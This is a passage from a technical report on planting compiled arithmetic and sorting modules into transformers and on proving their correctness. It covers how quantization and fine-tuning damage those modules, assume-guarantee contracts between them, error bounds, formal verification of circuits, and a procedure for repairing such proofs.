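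Quantizing the circuit itself failed. An error above 0.5 in a value can ruin a carry, and the error reached 37.4 at 8 bits and 81.0 at 4 bits. Sah attributes this to the smaller gate scales rounding to zero. If a bank of 39 gates shares one quantization scale, only the 11 largest gate scales stay nonzero at 8 bits and the five largest at 4 bits (calculated for this report). At 4 bits the error is as large as the largest partial sum, as it would be if the value had become zero.

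These results concern only one kind of circuit, an arithmetic circuit that relies on weights differing by many orders of magnitude. Ordinary quantization tools treat all weights alike and would destroy it. A module whose weights are all zeros and ones might easily tolerate quantization to 4 bits.

Sah did not fine-tune either model after adding the circuit, and used the add-on weights only as a rival method. The rest of this paragraph is therefore reasoning, not a result. The effect of fine-tuning probably depends on which weights it can change. If it changes only the language weights in the separate arrangement, the circuit keeps its weights and private inputs. Only the normalization factor can shift, and the circuit already tolerates large swings in it. The language model might still learn to continue differently after an answer. If fine-tuning can change every weight, the zeros between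 the two halves need not stay zero, and an uneven shift of 0.6 percent in a partial sum of 81 is enough to change a carry.

### Adding a second module after the first

The best evidence on later changes comes from small networks rather than language models. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *WeightCode*, had Claude Opus 5.5 write programs that read a trained network's weights and calculate new ones. One program made an image classifier with 3.7 million weights more robust to noise. In each of three blocks, it turned two MLP units that were nearly idle on clean images into a gate that detects the shift noise causes in the activations and subtracts it. The net gain in accuracy was 31.75 percentage points. Removing the first gate reduced the gain to 10.05 points, and removing all three returned the network to its original accuracy, so the gates cause the improvement.

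Li and colleagues then asked Claude to make the edited network robust to low contrast as well. Six programs, written in separate sessions, raised accuracy on low-contrast images by 5.2 to 14.5 points. Each changed accuracy on noisy images by less than a quarter of a point, and none changed the units of the first gate. Claude had the earlier program's code and could test candidates on noisy images. When the contrast improvement was made first, six noise programs left it almost unchanged.

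Li and colleagues ran a contrast program designed for the original network on the edited one. The program reused the two units of the first noise gate because they were idle on clean images. Of 4,000 noisy images, the network then misclassified 1,224 that it had previously classified correctly. Sah's circuit is also vulnerable because it is inactive on all text without a suitable equation. A pruning method that scores components by their activity on ordinary text would probably remove it.

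Li and colleagues also ran one limited test of gradient training after installation. They trained only the weights that a program had changed, on the same task, starting from the installed values. The net gains were 33.35 points for noise and 18.00 for contrast, about the same as before training. Training the same weights from their original values gained only 3.60 and 0.72 points. Gradient descent thus preserved a working solution that it could hardly find from the original weights. But the task rewarded the installed behavior, the other weights stayed frozen, and Li and colleagues did not check whether the gates worked the same way after training. Fine-tuning on an unrelated task remains untested.

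A module may need less protection if it is easy to reinstall. When Li and colleagues copied the edits unchanged to independently trained classifiers, the gains disappeared. When they reran the programs on those networks, ten programs kept between 83 and 110 percent of their original gains on average, because each run measured the new network and selected where to write. Sah's automatic compiler takes less than seven seconds per circuit and needs only a few dozen measurements of activation size. It would therefore make sense to fine-tune a language model first and add the circuit afterwards, although Sah has not tried this order.

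Reinstalling a program after a small edit risks changing many of its answers. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, had Claude write science facts into small transformers, then deleted single lines from the source and rebuilt the weights. In one transformer, a deletion changed 4.8 of 3,530 test answers on average. In another, it changed 38 percent of them. The build script for that transformer drew the codes for all facts from one sequence of random numbers, so deleting a line shifted every code after it.

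## What a proof about one module requires of the others

A planted module's specification covers only its behavior on valid inputs. A proof about the whole network that uses this specification must also show that the module's inputs are valid, and most of them come from other modules. Software engineers handle this kind of dependence with assume-guarantee reasoning. They write a contract for each component, consisting of an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs when the assumption holds, and prove each contract separately. If one component's guarantee implies the next one's assumption, the second component's guarantee holds whenever the first one's assumption does. Further components can be added in the same way.

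Such chains can become circular when two components each rely on the other. This can't happen within a single pass through a transformer, because each layer reads only what earlier layers have written.

A contract is an implication, so it holds trivially whenever its assumption is false. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, includes these trivial cases in its definition of the probability that a contract holds. It follows that if a component's assumption fails in 99 percent of runs, its contract holds in at least 99 percent of them, whatever the component does. We therefore can't conclude much from a high probability without checking how often the assumption is true.

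In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025), at every time step a component may assume its condition and must keep its guarantee. In a transformer, layers correspond to time steps, so a variable that layer 1 writes and layer 5 reads must stay correct through every layer in between.

### A contract for a planted module

A contract for a planted module $m$ needs the set $V$ of values its input variable can take, the encodings of its input and output, the function $f$ and an error $e$. Let the columns of $B$ be the directions the module reads and the columns of $B'$ the directions it writes. The contract then states that for every $v$ in $V$ and every residual vector $x$,

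$$\|xB - \mathrm{enc}(v)\| \le e_{\text{in}} \;\Longrightarrow\; \|m(x)B' - \mathrm{enc}'(f(v))\| \le e$$

For an attention head, $x$ is the table of vectors at all positions and $v$ is the list of values at those positions. For MLP 1 in `frac_prevs`, $V$ is the set of tokens, the input encoding is one-hot, the output encoding is numerical, and $f$ is 1 for the token `x` and 0 for every other token.

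The contract has to specify the encodings. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, warns that contracts are not enough if the interface between two components doesn't preserve the meaning of what passes between them. In the compressed `sort_unique`, for example, MLP 1 might satisfy a contract to write `target_pos` as a magnitude while the next head satisfies one to read it as a one-hot vector, so the contracts would not fit together even though both held.

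The formula describes what $m$ adds to the stream, whereas the next module reads the total. If $x'$ is the stream at that point and $o_c$ is what component $c$ has added so far, counting the embedding as a component, then

$$x'B' = m(x)B' + \sum_{c \neq m} o_c B'$$

The chain holds only if the sum on the right is zero or small enough to fit within the next module's $e_{\text{in}}$.

In a freshly compiled network the sum is zero, because Lindner and colleagues give each variable an orthogonal subspace that no other variable uses at any layer. Checking this takes no test data, because a component whose output matrix has only zeros in a variable's columns can't write to that variable on any input. The proof then needs only the contracts and a check of where the zeros are.

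Even Tracr makes one exception, in the pair of modules that counts selected tokens, where the MLP also erases what the head wrote at the BOS position. Without this step, BOS would have a `target_pos` of 0, the same as the smallest number in the input. The second head in `sort_unique` would then give BOS a score of 150 (100 for the match plus the usual 50 for being BOS) and the smallest number a score of 100. Nearly all the attention would go to BOS, and the first place in the sorted output would stay empty (worked out here). The contract for MLP 1 therefore has to cover the BOS position too, even though the program has no value there.

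### How errors combine

Once modules are no longer exact, the errors have to be followed along the chain. Suppose a module's output changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in its input, and its output on an exact input is wrong by at most $e_2$. If $\hat x$ differs from the exact input $x$ by at most $e_1$, then

$$|m(\hat x) - f(x)| \;\le\; |m(\hat x) - m(x)| + |m(x) - f(x)| \;\le\; L e_1 + e_2$$

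Here $f(x)$ is the correct output for $x$. A module that reads several variables has a separate sensitivity $L$ for each, and the corresponding error terms are added. For $n$ modules in a row, each with sensitivity $L$ and its own error $e$, the bound is $e(1 + L + \dots + L^{n-1})$. With $L = 3$ and $e = 0.001$, the bound is 0.013 after three modules and 0.364 after six. With $L = 1/2$ and the same $e$, it stays below 0.002 for any number of modules.

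The sensitivities of Tracr's modules differ widely. The table covers variables with values between 0 and 1 (calculated here from Tracr's designs).

| Module | Input error | Resulting output error |
|---|---|---|
| head that averages a numerical variable | each value off by $e$ | at most $e$ |
| the same head | scores of selected tokens differ by up to $e$ before scaling | up to $25e$ |
| MLP lookup on a pair of one-hot variables | each entry off by $e$ | up to $2e$ in each pair's entry |
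| MLP with a numerical input | off by $e$ | none within its tolerance, a wrong value beyond it |

The factor of 25 arises because Tracr multiplies scores by 100 and, when two groups of tokens share the attention equally, the split shifts by a quarter of the difference between their scaled scores.

The lookup on a pair uses one hidden unit for each combination of values, which computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i + x_j - 1)$. If both inputs are 1, the result is 1. If compression has reduced both to 0.95, the result is 0.9. If each later step combines two results from the step before, the results are 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and then 0. An error of 5 percent can therefore erase a variable in five steps, even though each module does exactly what its weights specify.

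Unlike in the other rows of the table, the error in the last row doesn't carry over, because such an MLP gives the same output for any input inside the right bucket. Tracr's heads can compare only one-hot variables, so an average must go through an MLP of this kind before a later head can use it in a comparison. This puts a rounding step just before the most sensitive input in the table.

### The counting primitive

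Tracr's counting primitive shows how contracts work with actual numbers. The head outputs $1/(1+w)$ for a count of $w$, and the MLP recovers $w$. If the MLP switches midway between neighboring values, the error it tolerates is half the distance to the nearest one:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{1+w} - \frac{1}{2+w}\right) = \frac{1}{2(1+w)(2+w)}$$

The value for $w-1$ is farther away, so $w+1$ sets the limit. The next table, calculated for this report, shows how quickly the tolerance shrinks. The last column gives how far interference can lower BOS's score relative to the counted tokens, before multiplication by 100, without changing the count.

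| Count $w$ | Head's output | Tolerated error in the output | Tolerated drop in BOS's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.083 | 0.0034 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.017 | 0.0011 |
| 9 | 0.100 | 0.0045 | 0.0005 |

Tracr builds a head that selects a single token in almost the same way as a head that counts to nine, but the selecting head still works when interference of 0.2 shifts its scores, while the counting head fails at 0.0005. Rounding the scaled scores in 16-bit BF16 arithmetic could change a count, because numbers near 100 are half a unit apart in that format.

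The MLP's contract must also allow for the width of each step, because a ReLU layer is continuous and can't jump from one value to the next. A common design for a step at threshold $t$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(S(a-t)+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(S(a-t))$, which rises from 0 to 1 between $t - 1/S$ and $t$. With $S = 100$, the rise is 0.01 wide, but the outputs for counts of nine and ten are only 0.0091 apart. An input with a count of ten would then fall on the slope even without any error, and the MLP would write a mixture of two codes. Tracr's accuracy setting for these layers is 100 by default. If it acts like $S$ here, programs that count to ten need a higher value.

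With a suitable slope, the contracts for `sort_unique` fit together as follows.

| Module | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| head in attention 1 | exact one-hot tokens | a value within $e_1$ of $1/(1+w)$ |
| MLP 1 | a value within the tolerance for $w$ | the exact one-hot code for $w$, and nothing at BOS |
| head in attention 2 | exact one-hot `target_pos`, `indices` and `tokens` | the token whose `target_pos` equals the position |

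The first two contracts connect if $e_1$ is below the tolerance for every count that can occur. This is easily true in the uncompressed network, since an uncounted token gets only $e^{-100}$ of a counted token's weight. The second and third connect because MLP 1 rounds, so none of $e_1$ reaches the second head as long as it is within the tolerance.

A proof is best divided right after such a rounding step, because the second half can then start from a short list of exact codes, regardless of how the first half arrived at them. A program that sorts ten different numbers from a vocabulary of 20 has about 670 billion possible inputs. Checking its modules separately involves only 541 cases (calculated here): 400 pairs of tokens for the first head, 11 counts for the MLP, 110 pairs of places and positions for the second head, and 20 tokens for the second head to copy. It also requires some algebra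 to get from the scores to the average.

Dividing the proof between the first head and the MLP instead would require the second half to carry $e_1$ as a range. This would still work, because the MLP's contract accepts a range. Dividing it in the middle of several pair lookups would be worse, because each lookup doubles the range.

### Everything else that writes to the interface

In addition to good contracts for all the planted modules, a proof must account for the rest of the network, which is easy to forget. It must show that, for every permitted input, the other components either write nothing into the directions through which the modules communicate or write a total that stays within the tolerance.

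The condition covers every component that runs before the reading module, even those that run before the module that writes the variable, because the residual stream is a sum. It applies at every position, including BOS, because attention heads read from all positions. Components that run after the last reader can be ignored.

In a compressed or retrained network, the output matrices no longer contain convenient zeros, for instance because variables share directions. A proof then needs an upper limit on each component's contribution. This report derives a simple one for attention heads. A head's attention weights are positive and sum to one, so wherever the head attends, its output along any direction $r$ lies between the smallest and largest values of $xW_{OV}r$ over the permitted residual vectors $x$. For an MLP layer, one can multiply each hidden unit's largest possible activation by the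 size of its output weight along $r$, then add up the products.

Adding these limits can give a much larger total than tests would suggest. If ten supposedly idle components each add either 0.002 or −0.002 to the head's output in `sort_unique`, with independent signs, the total is typically around 0.006, within the tolerance of 0.017 for a count of four. If all ten are negative, the total is −0.02 and the token goes to the wrong place. This happens on one input in 1,024, so a test on 100 random inputs would miss it 91 percent of the time (calculated here).

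Separate limits can also be too pessimistic when components cancel each other, as the two outside the circuit do in the $3x + 2$ network. A proof can treat that pair as one component with a guarantee of zero, but someone first has to notice that the two cancel. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a similar example, in which two nodes of a small logic circuit cancel. A search that removes one node at a time keeps both, because removing either alone makes the output wrong. The search must also try pairs to find that neither node is necessary, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the network.

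### What interventions can and cannot establish

Interchange interventions are a good way to find candidate contracts, and a single failure refutes a contract that covers the tested case. But passing on a sample of inputs doesn't prove a contract. If a module passes on 24,000 random inputs, the size of the largest validation sets that Gupta and colleagues used, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about one in 8,000. For the program that sorts ten numbers out of 20, that still allows up to 84 million failing inputs (calculated here).

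Interventions also test only part of what the contract covers. They insert values that occurred in real runs, whereas the assumption allows any value within $e_{\text{in}}$ of a valid encoding. A network can pass every possible interchange intervention and still tolerate almost no deviation from the values seen in real runs. After slight compression, its modules routinely receive inputs that no intervention produced.

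Hadad and colleagues replace sampling with proof. Their method uses a neural network verifier, a program that either proves that a network's output stays within given limits for a whole region of inputs or finds an exception. They define a circuit as robust to patching if the following holds for each input $x_j$ on a fixed list:

$$\|f_C(x_j \mid \text{rest} = \alpha) - f_G(x_j)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every reachable } \alpha$$

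Here $f_G$ is the whole network and $f_C$ is the circuit, with the activations of all other components set to $\alpha$. The reachable $\alpha$ are the combinations of activations that those components produce on inputs from a continuous region. The condition resembles the strict intervention test, but it covers every source input in the region and replaces everything outside the circuit at once. To check it, Hadad and colleagues join the network to a copy of the circuit. The network processes an arbitrary input $z$ from the region and passes the activations of the components outside the circuit to the copy, which processes $x_j$, so one query to the verifier covers every $z$.

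A second kind of robustness, defined for the input, requires the circuit to agree with the network within $\delta$ on every input in a region around the listed ones, with the other components held at fixed values.

They tested the method on image models that verification researchers commonly use, with α-β-CROWN, a leading verifier. Their circuits had much stronger guarantees than circuits found by sampling, which even infinitesimal changes could break. This is good evidence that a circuit with no margin can pass a sampled test. For planted modules, the method would come close to proving that unlisted components don't matter, but only for the inputs $x_j$ on the list. It also compares the circuit with the network's own output, so the two could match perfectly while both compute something other than the program. Each module would therefore still need a contract for its function.

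### Verifying a network in pieces

Few researchers have applied contracts inside a neural network. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) comes closest. Its solver runs on special optimization hardware that can't handle enough variables for a deep network, so the method cuts the network after some layer. A faster calculation finds lower and upper limits for each activation at the cut, and the solver then checks the remaining layers for every combination of values within those limits. The limits act as the first part's guarantee and the second part's assumption.

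If the check succeeds, the result holds for the whole network. A failure may come from a combination of activations that the first part never produces, because separate limits ignore how activations depend on each other. This problem is severe for one-hot variables (worked out here). Each entry of `target_pos` can be 0 or 1, so the limits also allow all the entries to be 1 at once, and the next head would fail on that input. For a compiled network, the proof can avoid the problem by listing the six valid codes instead of using limits.

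Module size matters because verifiers still often fail on whole networks, as the low success rates in floating-point verification show. Planted modules are far smaller. In the five-token `sort_unique`, the part of MLP 1 that recovers the count has a single numerical input and needs five switches. With two hidden units per switch, its output is made of straight segments that meet at ten points at most. Checking those points and the ends of the input range is enough to decide exactly whether this part meets its contract, apart from rounding errors in the arithmetic (worked out here).

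*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) covers machines controlled by neural networks. It describes Vehicle, a language for specifying neural networks. An engineer writes the specification once, and Vehicle turns it into a loss function for training, queries for a neural network verifier, and a statement that a theorem prover can use in a proof about the rest of the system. The paper mentions only one earlier attempt to verify such systems compositionally. The network is a single component in this paper, but an engineer could in principle give each planted module its own specification and use the theorem prover to combine the specifications.

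Jiang and colleagues verify programs instead of weights. They use C-RASP, a simple language that captures what transformers can express, and translate its programs into a form that existing model checkers accept. A model checker could then prove, for instance, that a program gives the right answer on every permitted input. The proof would apply to a compiled network only as far as contracts show that its weights implement the program. None of these works proves such contracts for the heads and MLP layers of a compiled transformer.

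## Which parts of a proof must be redone after compression or training

A proof built from contracts applies to one particular set of weights, so any change to the network puts the whole proof in doubt, but most changes damage only part of it. The table, derived here from the definition of a contract, shows how five kinds of change affect the module contracts, the checks at the interfaces and the limits on what other components write there.

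| Change | What stands | What needs new constants | What is void |
|---|---|---|---|
| frozen modules behind a known projection, as in the compressed `frac_prevs` | every module's function | errors at the interfaces | nothing, unless an error exceeds a module's tolerance |
| a new encoding, as with `target_pos` | contracts of modules that neither write nor read the variable | errors at the other interfaces | the writer's guarantee and every reader's assumption |
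| a wrapper after an intact module, as in the shortcut for counting b's | the module's contract and those before it | limits on what the wrapper writes elsewhere | the old theorem about the output |
| a distorted early module under a working output, as in the max identifier | later contracts, though their assumptions may now be false | errors of the later modules, if their weights changed too | the early module's contract and the chain that starts from it |
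| work spread over many components, as in one GPT-2-sized network that closes brackets | perhaps some contracts of single components | limits on every component that shares the work | the claim that no other component contributes |

### Frozen modules and new constants

When training changes only the projection $W$, each module still applies the same function to whatever it reads. A contract that limits the output error for a given input error therefore remains true, and only the input errors have to be worked out again. For a variable $x_j$, the formula for reading through $WW^\top$ gives

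$$|(xWW^\top)_j - x_j| \;\le\; \big|\|w_j\|^2 - 1\big|\,|x_j| + \sum_{i \neq j} |w_i \cdot w_j|\,|x_i|$$

A computer can calculate this bound from the overlap table almost instantly. Knowing the program makes the bound tighter. For example, if each of the five position codes in `frac_prevs` overlaps a variable by 0.1, adding the overlaps gives an error bound of 0.5. But a token has only one position, so the error is at most 0.1 (calculated here).

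A contract is also more likely to survive compression if it assumes no more than its module needs. Compression removed the codes for a, b and c from `frac_prevs`, so a contract for MLP 1 that assumes a complete one-hot token code would no longer apply. But MLP 1 only checks for an x, so a contract can still hold if it assumes only that the entry for x is close to 1 when the token is x and close to 0 otherwise.

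### The same function in a new encoding

If MLP 1 in the compressed `sort_unique` still finds the right position for every token, the function in its contract is unchanged. But the contract is now false, because it also specifies a one-hot output and the compressed MLP uses a different encoding. The next head's contract covers only one-hot inputs, so both contracts must be rewritten for the new encoding and proved again. The first head's contract needs at most new constants.

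Rewriting a contract can also reveal that the new encoding is not fully understood. The second head can't pick out middle places from a magnitude alone, so its new contract must include whatever other signal it uses.

The end-to-end property can still be true when a contract is void. For example, training might reverse the sign of `is_x` in MLP 1 and reverse it again in the head that averages it. Both contracts would then be false, but the network's output would be unchanged on every input. The old proof no longer supports the property, but there may be another proof that does.

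The max identifier trained at the highest learning rate may well be at least 99 percent accurate on uncorrelated strings, but no proof of this can use the original sorting contract. The same network failed on most correlated strings, so anyone seeking a new proof should first state exactly which inputs it must cover.

### Wrappers and shared work

A wrapper is the easiest change to handle if it comes after the module. In the counting example, the theorem that the network returns the number of a's becomes false. Proving that it returns the number of a's plus $q$ requires only one new contract for the wrapper and a check that the wrapper writes nothing into other interfaces. If the added weight is inside the counting head, as the pruning results suggest, the head needs a new contract too.

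The hardest change to handle is when components come to share a step. Somani looked for small circuits in a GPT-2-sized network that had to pick the right closing bracket. One circuit was right on 247 of 256 new prompts, and another, selected with more data, was right on 255. The first circuit that made no errors on new prompts contained all 144 attention heads. Researchers can treat components that share a step as one large module and prove a contract for their total output, but here that module would be almost the whole network. Closing a quotation mark requires the same kind of algorithm, and Somani built a circuit for it with only three connections, so the difficulty of the task doesn't explain why the bracket circuit was so large.

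### Proofs that use the mechanism

The main evidence on how much knowing a mechanism helps with proofs comes from Gross and colleagues. They trained 151 networks from different random seeds, rather than compiling them, to return the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each network had one attention head, no MLP layer and a 32-dimensional residual stream. The networks averaged 99.92 percent accuracy over all possible inputs. They all worked in much the same way, with the head attending more strongly to larger numbers and copying what it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.4.

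Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies: one that tries every input, one whose number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, and 100 that need less computation. Trying every input took about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations per network. The cubic strategy took $2^{25}$, about four million times fewer, and guaranteed an accuracy of 95.3 percent on average.

The cubic strategy works because attention produces a weighted average. For the input 5 9 3 7, the proof only has to check inputs that end in 7 and contain only 9, 7 and 5 or only 9, 7 and 3. If the network outputs 9 on all of them, it also outputs 9 on the original input. This leaves about 87,000 combinations of a largest number, a last number and one other number, each with a few possible counts of those numbers, instead of 16.8 million inputs (calculated here).

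Proof strategies that need less computation use more of the mechanism and give weaker guarantees. One class of strategies took about $2^{21}$ operations and guaranteed 70.2 percent. Without a trick for adding up errors, the guarantee fell to 34.9 percent with about the same number of operations. The trick applies when two terms depend on the same variable. If a proof takes the worst case of each term separately, it may assume two different values for that variable. Moving the predictable part of one term into the other avoids most of this loss. Errors that reach a planted module along several routes often depend on the same token, so the trick should be useful there too.

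Shorter proofs tended to have looser bounds. Among proofs of the same type, bounds were tighter for networks that matched the assumed mechanism more closely.

### Noise that compounds

Gross and colleagues identify unexplained noise as a central obstacle. The matrix that determines attention in their networks is the product of several others, and one pattern, the size of the number attended to, explains almost all of it. Approximating the whole product by that pattern causes little error. Approximating each factor separately, and assuming the errors combine in the worst possible way, gives an error bound that is orders of magnitude too large to give a useful guarantee. Multiplying the matrices first avoids this problem but makes the proof longer. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't add up in practice.

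This obstacle should affect compression and fine-tuning differently (this is the report's own argument). A freshly compiled network has almost no noise. Compression with frozen modules adds interference, all from one known table. Unrestricted fine-tuning can change every weight slightly, in ways that have no simple description. A proof can still multiply out the matrices between two nonlinear steps, which takes little compute in a toy network, but it can't do this across a softmax or a ReLU. Worst-case errors therefore build up from layer to layer unless an MLP that rounds its input removes them.

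### What carries over to a changed network

Gross and colleagues did not transfer a finished proof from one network to another. Each strategy is a program that calculates an accuracy bound from the weights, together with a general theorem that the bound never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. They wrote each strategy once and ran it again on every network. If a network lacks the expected mechanism, the program returns a low number, not a false guarantee. (The theorems are about exact real numbers, and Gross and colleagues left rounding errors to future work.)

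Contracts for planted modules could take the same form. A program would read the weights and each variable's directions and return a guaranteed error bound for each module. After compression or mild fine-tuning, rerunning the program would give the new constants. If a variable's encoding changed, a new program would be needed, because the old one was written for the old encoding.

If only the input distribution changes, even less has to be redone. Gross and colleagues bound the accuracy on each group of inputs separately and then combine the bounds, so a new distribution only requires changing how much each group counts. The combined bound may be poor, however, if inputs that used to be rare become common.

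Parts of a finished proof can also be reused. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) mentions earlier methods that reuse results after fine-tuning, and *MUC-G4* (2025) applies the idea to compressed networks. It saves small sets of contradictory conditions, each of which rules out part of the search for a counterexample. Most of these sets remained valid after quantization. An acceptable share also survived pruning, but the rest of the search could require more computation because pruning changed the relationships between neurons. These are ordinary verification proofs that do not use contracts for modules.

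### Later proofs about small networks

Gross and colleagues' networks had no MLP layers. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended the approach to an MLP layer with 512 neurons, in a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59. They found that the neurons approximate an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi \;=\; \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\!\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

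Here $a$ and $b$ are the inputs, $c$ is a possible answer and $k$ is one of a few frequencies the network uses. Each neuron contributes one rectangle under the curve, and the result is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. Yip and colleagues proved upper bounds of 0.48 to 0.70 on the layer's relative error, depending on the frequency. The actual error was 0.03 to 0.05. The bounds are therefore far from tight, but the computation the proof requires grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. Of 151 networks, 100 fully matched the frequency pattern that the explanation requires.

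Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, obtained much tighter bounds, though not for every network. They trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to combine two rearrangements of five objects, a task with 14,400 possible inputs. From each network they built an idealized version that follows the supposed mechanism exactly. The trained network is proved correct on an input if the idealized version's margin for the right answer is larger than the possible difference between the two networks. The method guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks and took 0.75 seconds on average, versus 2.20 seconds for trying every input.

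The bound was close to zero for roughly half the networks. Wu and colleagues found that many of these networks deviated from the mechanism in specific ways, such as lacking some of the required neurons. An earlier explanation of the same kind of network gave a bound of zero every time. A failed proof can therefore suggest that a mechanism is missing or misunderstood, but Wu and colleagues warn that a proof may also fail because some of its steps use needlessly pessimistic estimates.

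The method suits compiled transformers particularly well, because the original compiled network can serve as the idealized version. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* proves a similar result for a pruned network and its original. If no output differs by more than $\tau$ between them, and one network's top score leads every other by more than $2\tau$, both networks give the same answer, because the top score can fall by at most $\tau$ while another rises by at most $\tau$. A compiled network that scores the right token 1 and all others 0 therefore keeps its answer if every score changes by less than 0.5 (calculated here), but proving that the changes are small enough is the hard part.

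Proofs have been difficult to scale up, partly because someone has to write each proof strategy by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate proofs from a crosscoder, a network trained to describe the activations of many layers with one list of features. The proof tracks errors through the layers using essentially the same rule as for contracts. On a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the method gave meaningful bounds within single MLP layers but not for the whole model.

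The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' work, considers provable guarantees for large neural networks unworkable as a long-term goal, though it sees their work as a useful step toward alternatives. The results so far are consistent with this view, but they don't rule out proofs for small modules with known functions.

### Finding circuits with guarantees

If training has moved a step or spread it across components, a proof first needs a list of the components that now perform it. Hadad and colleagues look for these by removing components one at a time, keeping each removal only if a verifier proves that the remaining circuit still agrees with the network. In their tests on four small image models, the circuits had about 5 to 66 neurons or filters.

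All the circuits they found this way provably agreed with the network over a region around each input. When they used sampled inputs instead of the verifier, 9.5 to 46.5 percent of the circuits agreed over the whole region, depending on the dataset. The two kinds of circuits were similar in size. The proofs took 3 to 50 minutes per circuit on average, while sampling took less than a second. Proving that the other components don't matter took up to 90 minutes. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, this approach and that of Gross and colleagues still work only on small models.

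*Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a different kind of guarantee, that the discovered circuit stays stable under limited edits to the dataset used to find it. In 40 runs on each of 100 image classes, the circuits for a class overlapped by 97.3 percent on average. This makes it less likely that a circuit is an accident of one search, but doesn't establish what the circuit computes.

Somani's three-connection circuit is the largest-scale example, because the network around it is the size of GPT-2. The circuit chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. Somani proved that it gives the right answer on 1,280 listed prompts, that each connection is necessary within the circuit, and that small disturbances just before the output don't change the answer. The proof does not cover any other prompts. The full check took 67 seconds. However, Somani constructed the circuit rather than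 discovering it, by removing the network's normalization and replacing an attention head with a program.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) proved upper bounds on how much a single layer of GPT-2 can differ from a more interpretable stand-in when the input varies within a region. Training the stand-in with the verifier's error estimate in its loss reduced the bound for one layer by about 90 percent. Current verifiers can't track a region of inputs through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff constructed a separate region at each layer from the activations of altered inputs. Each layer's guarantee therefore assumes that its input lies in that region, and nobody has proved that the earlier layers ensure this.

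### When to check every input instead

A vocabulary of $V$ tokens gives $V^n$ inputs of length $n$. A computer can check all 1,024 inputs of the original `frac_prevs` in well under a second after every change to the weights. This check is exact and requires no contracts or knowledge of what the change did. Its advantage disappears quickly as inputs get longer, as the table shows for the networks of Gross and colleagues. The figures are averages over 151 networks trained for each length, with a vocabulary of 64.

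| Input length | Possible inputs | Operations to check them all | Operations for the cubic proof | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16.8 million | $2^{47}$ | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| 5 | 1.07 billion | $2^{54}$ | $2^{26}$ | 94.1% |
| 10 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | $2^{86}$ | $2^{28}$ | 91.4% |
| 20 | 1.3 × 10³⁶ | $2^{148}$ | $2^{29}$ | 88.4% |

At a trillion operations per second, checking every input would take about two minutes for length 4, five hours for length 5 and 2.5 million years for length 10 (this report's calculation). Gross and colleagues' cubic proofs for the longer inputs took less than two minutes.

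A modular proof is therefore worth writing when there are too many inputs to check and the modules are likely to keep their functions. It is most promising after compression with frozen modules, or after training that leaves most modules frozen. For the program that sorts ten numbers out of 20, checking the modules separately involves 541 cases. If only the part of the MLP that recovers the count has changed, only 11 of those cases and the limits on that part's output must be rechecked (calculated here). Unrestricted fine-tuning requires rechecking all 541, which still takes little compute, but the limits on what everything else writes may then be too loose to prove anything.

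A modular proof can also be useful for a small network if the claim is about more than the network's outputs. Somani points out that trying every prompt on a finite list is enough to compare answers, but it can't cover a continuous range of disturbances. Checking outputs also can't show that the network still uses a particular module.

### A procedure for repairing the proof

No published work seems to have repaired a modular proof for a compiled transformer after changing the network. The following procedure combines the methods above and is untested.

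1. Write down the property and the inputs it has to cover. If a computer can try all of them and only the output matters, do that and stop.

2. Rerun the cheap tests on every planted module, starting with the original readout and the module's own interchange interventions. A pass doesn't prove the old contract. Wu and colleagues repeated another group's interventions on a network that could not have worked as that group supposed, and the results still pointed in the expected direction.

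3. Recalculate the constants and go through the interfaces in layer order until one fails. Start with the first failure, because later modules may look broken only because they receive bad inputs. Feeding them correct inputs will show whether they need repair too.

4. If the module at the broken interface still computes its function, prove it again with new constants or in its new encoding. In the second case, every module that reads the variable also needs a new proof.

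5. If the module has lost its function or shares it with many others, but the original program still describes the task, retrain with the circuit in the loss, as in strict training. Freeze as much as possible. Somani trained only weights whose effect disappears when the program heads are removed, so training could not create a new bypass. But a backup route already existed, and without those heads the network still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly. After retraining, return to step 2, since any contract that depends on the trained weights needs checking again.

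6. If only the output matters, or retraining fails, try to prove a bound for the whole network. A verifier may manage this directly if the network is small. Otherwise, compare the changed network with the compiled one and check whether the compiled network's margin is more than twice the largest possible difference in any output. If that bound is too loose as well, test a large random sample and report the result as an estimated error rate, not as a proof.
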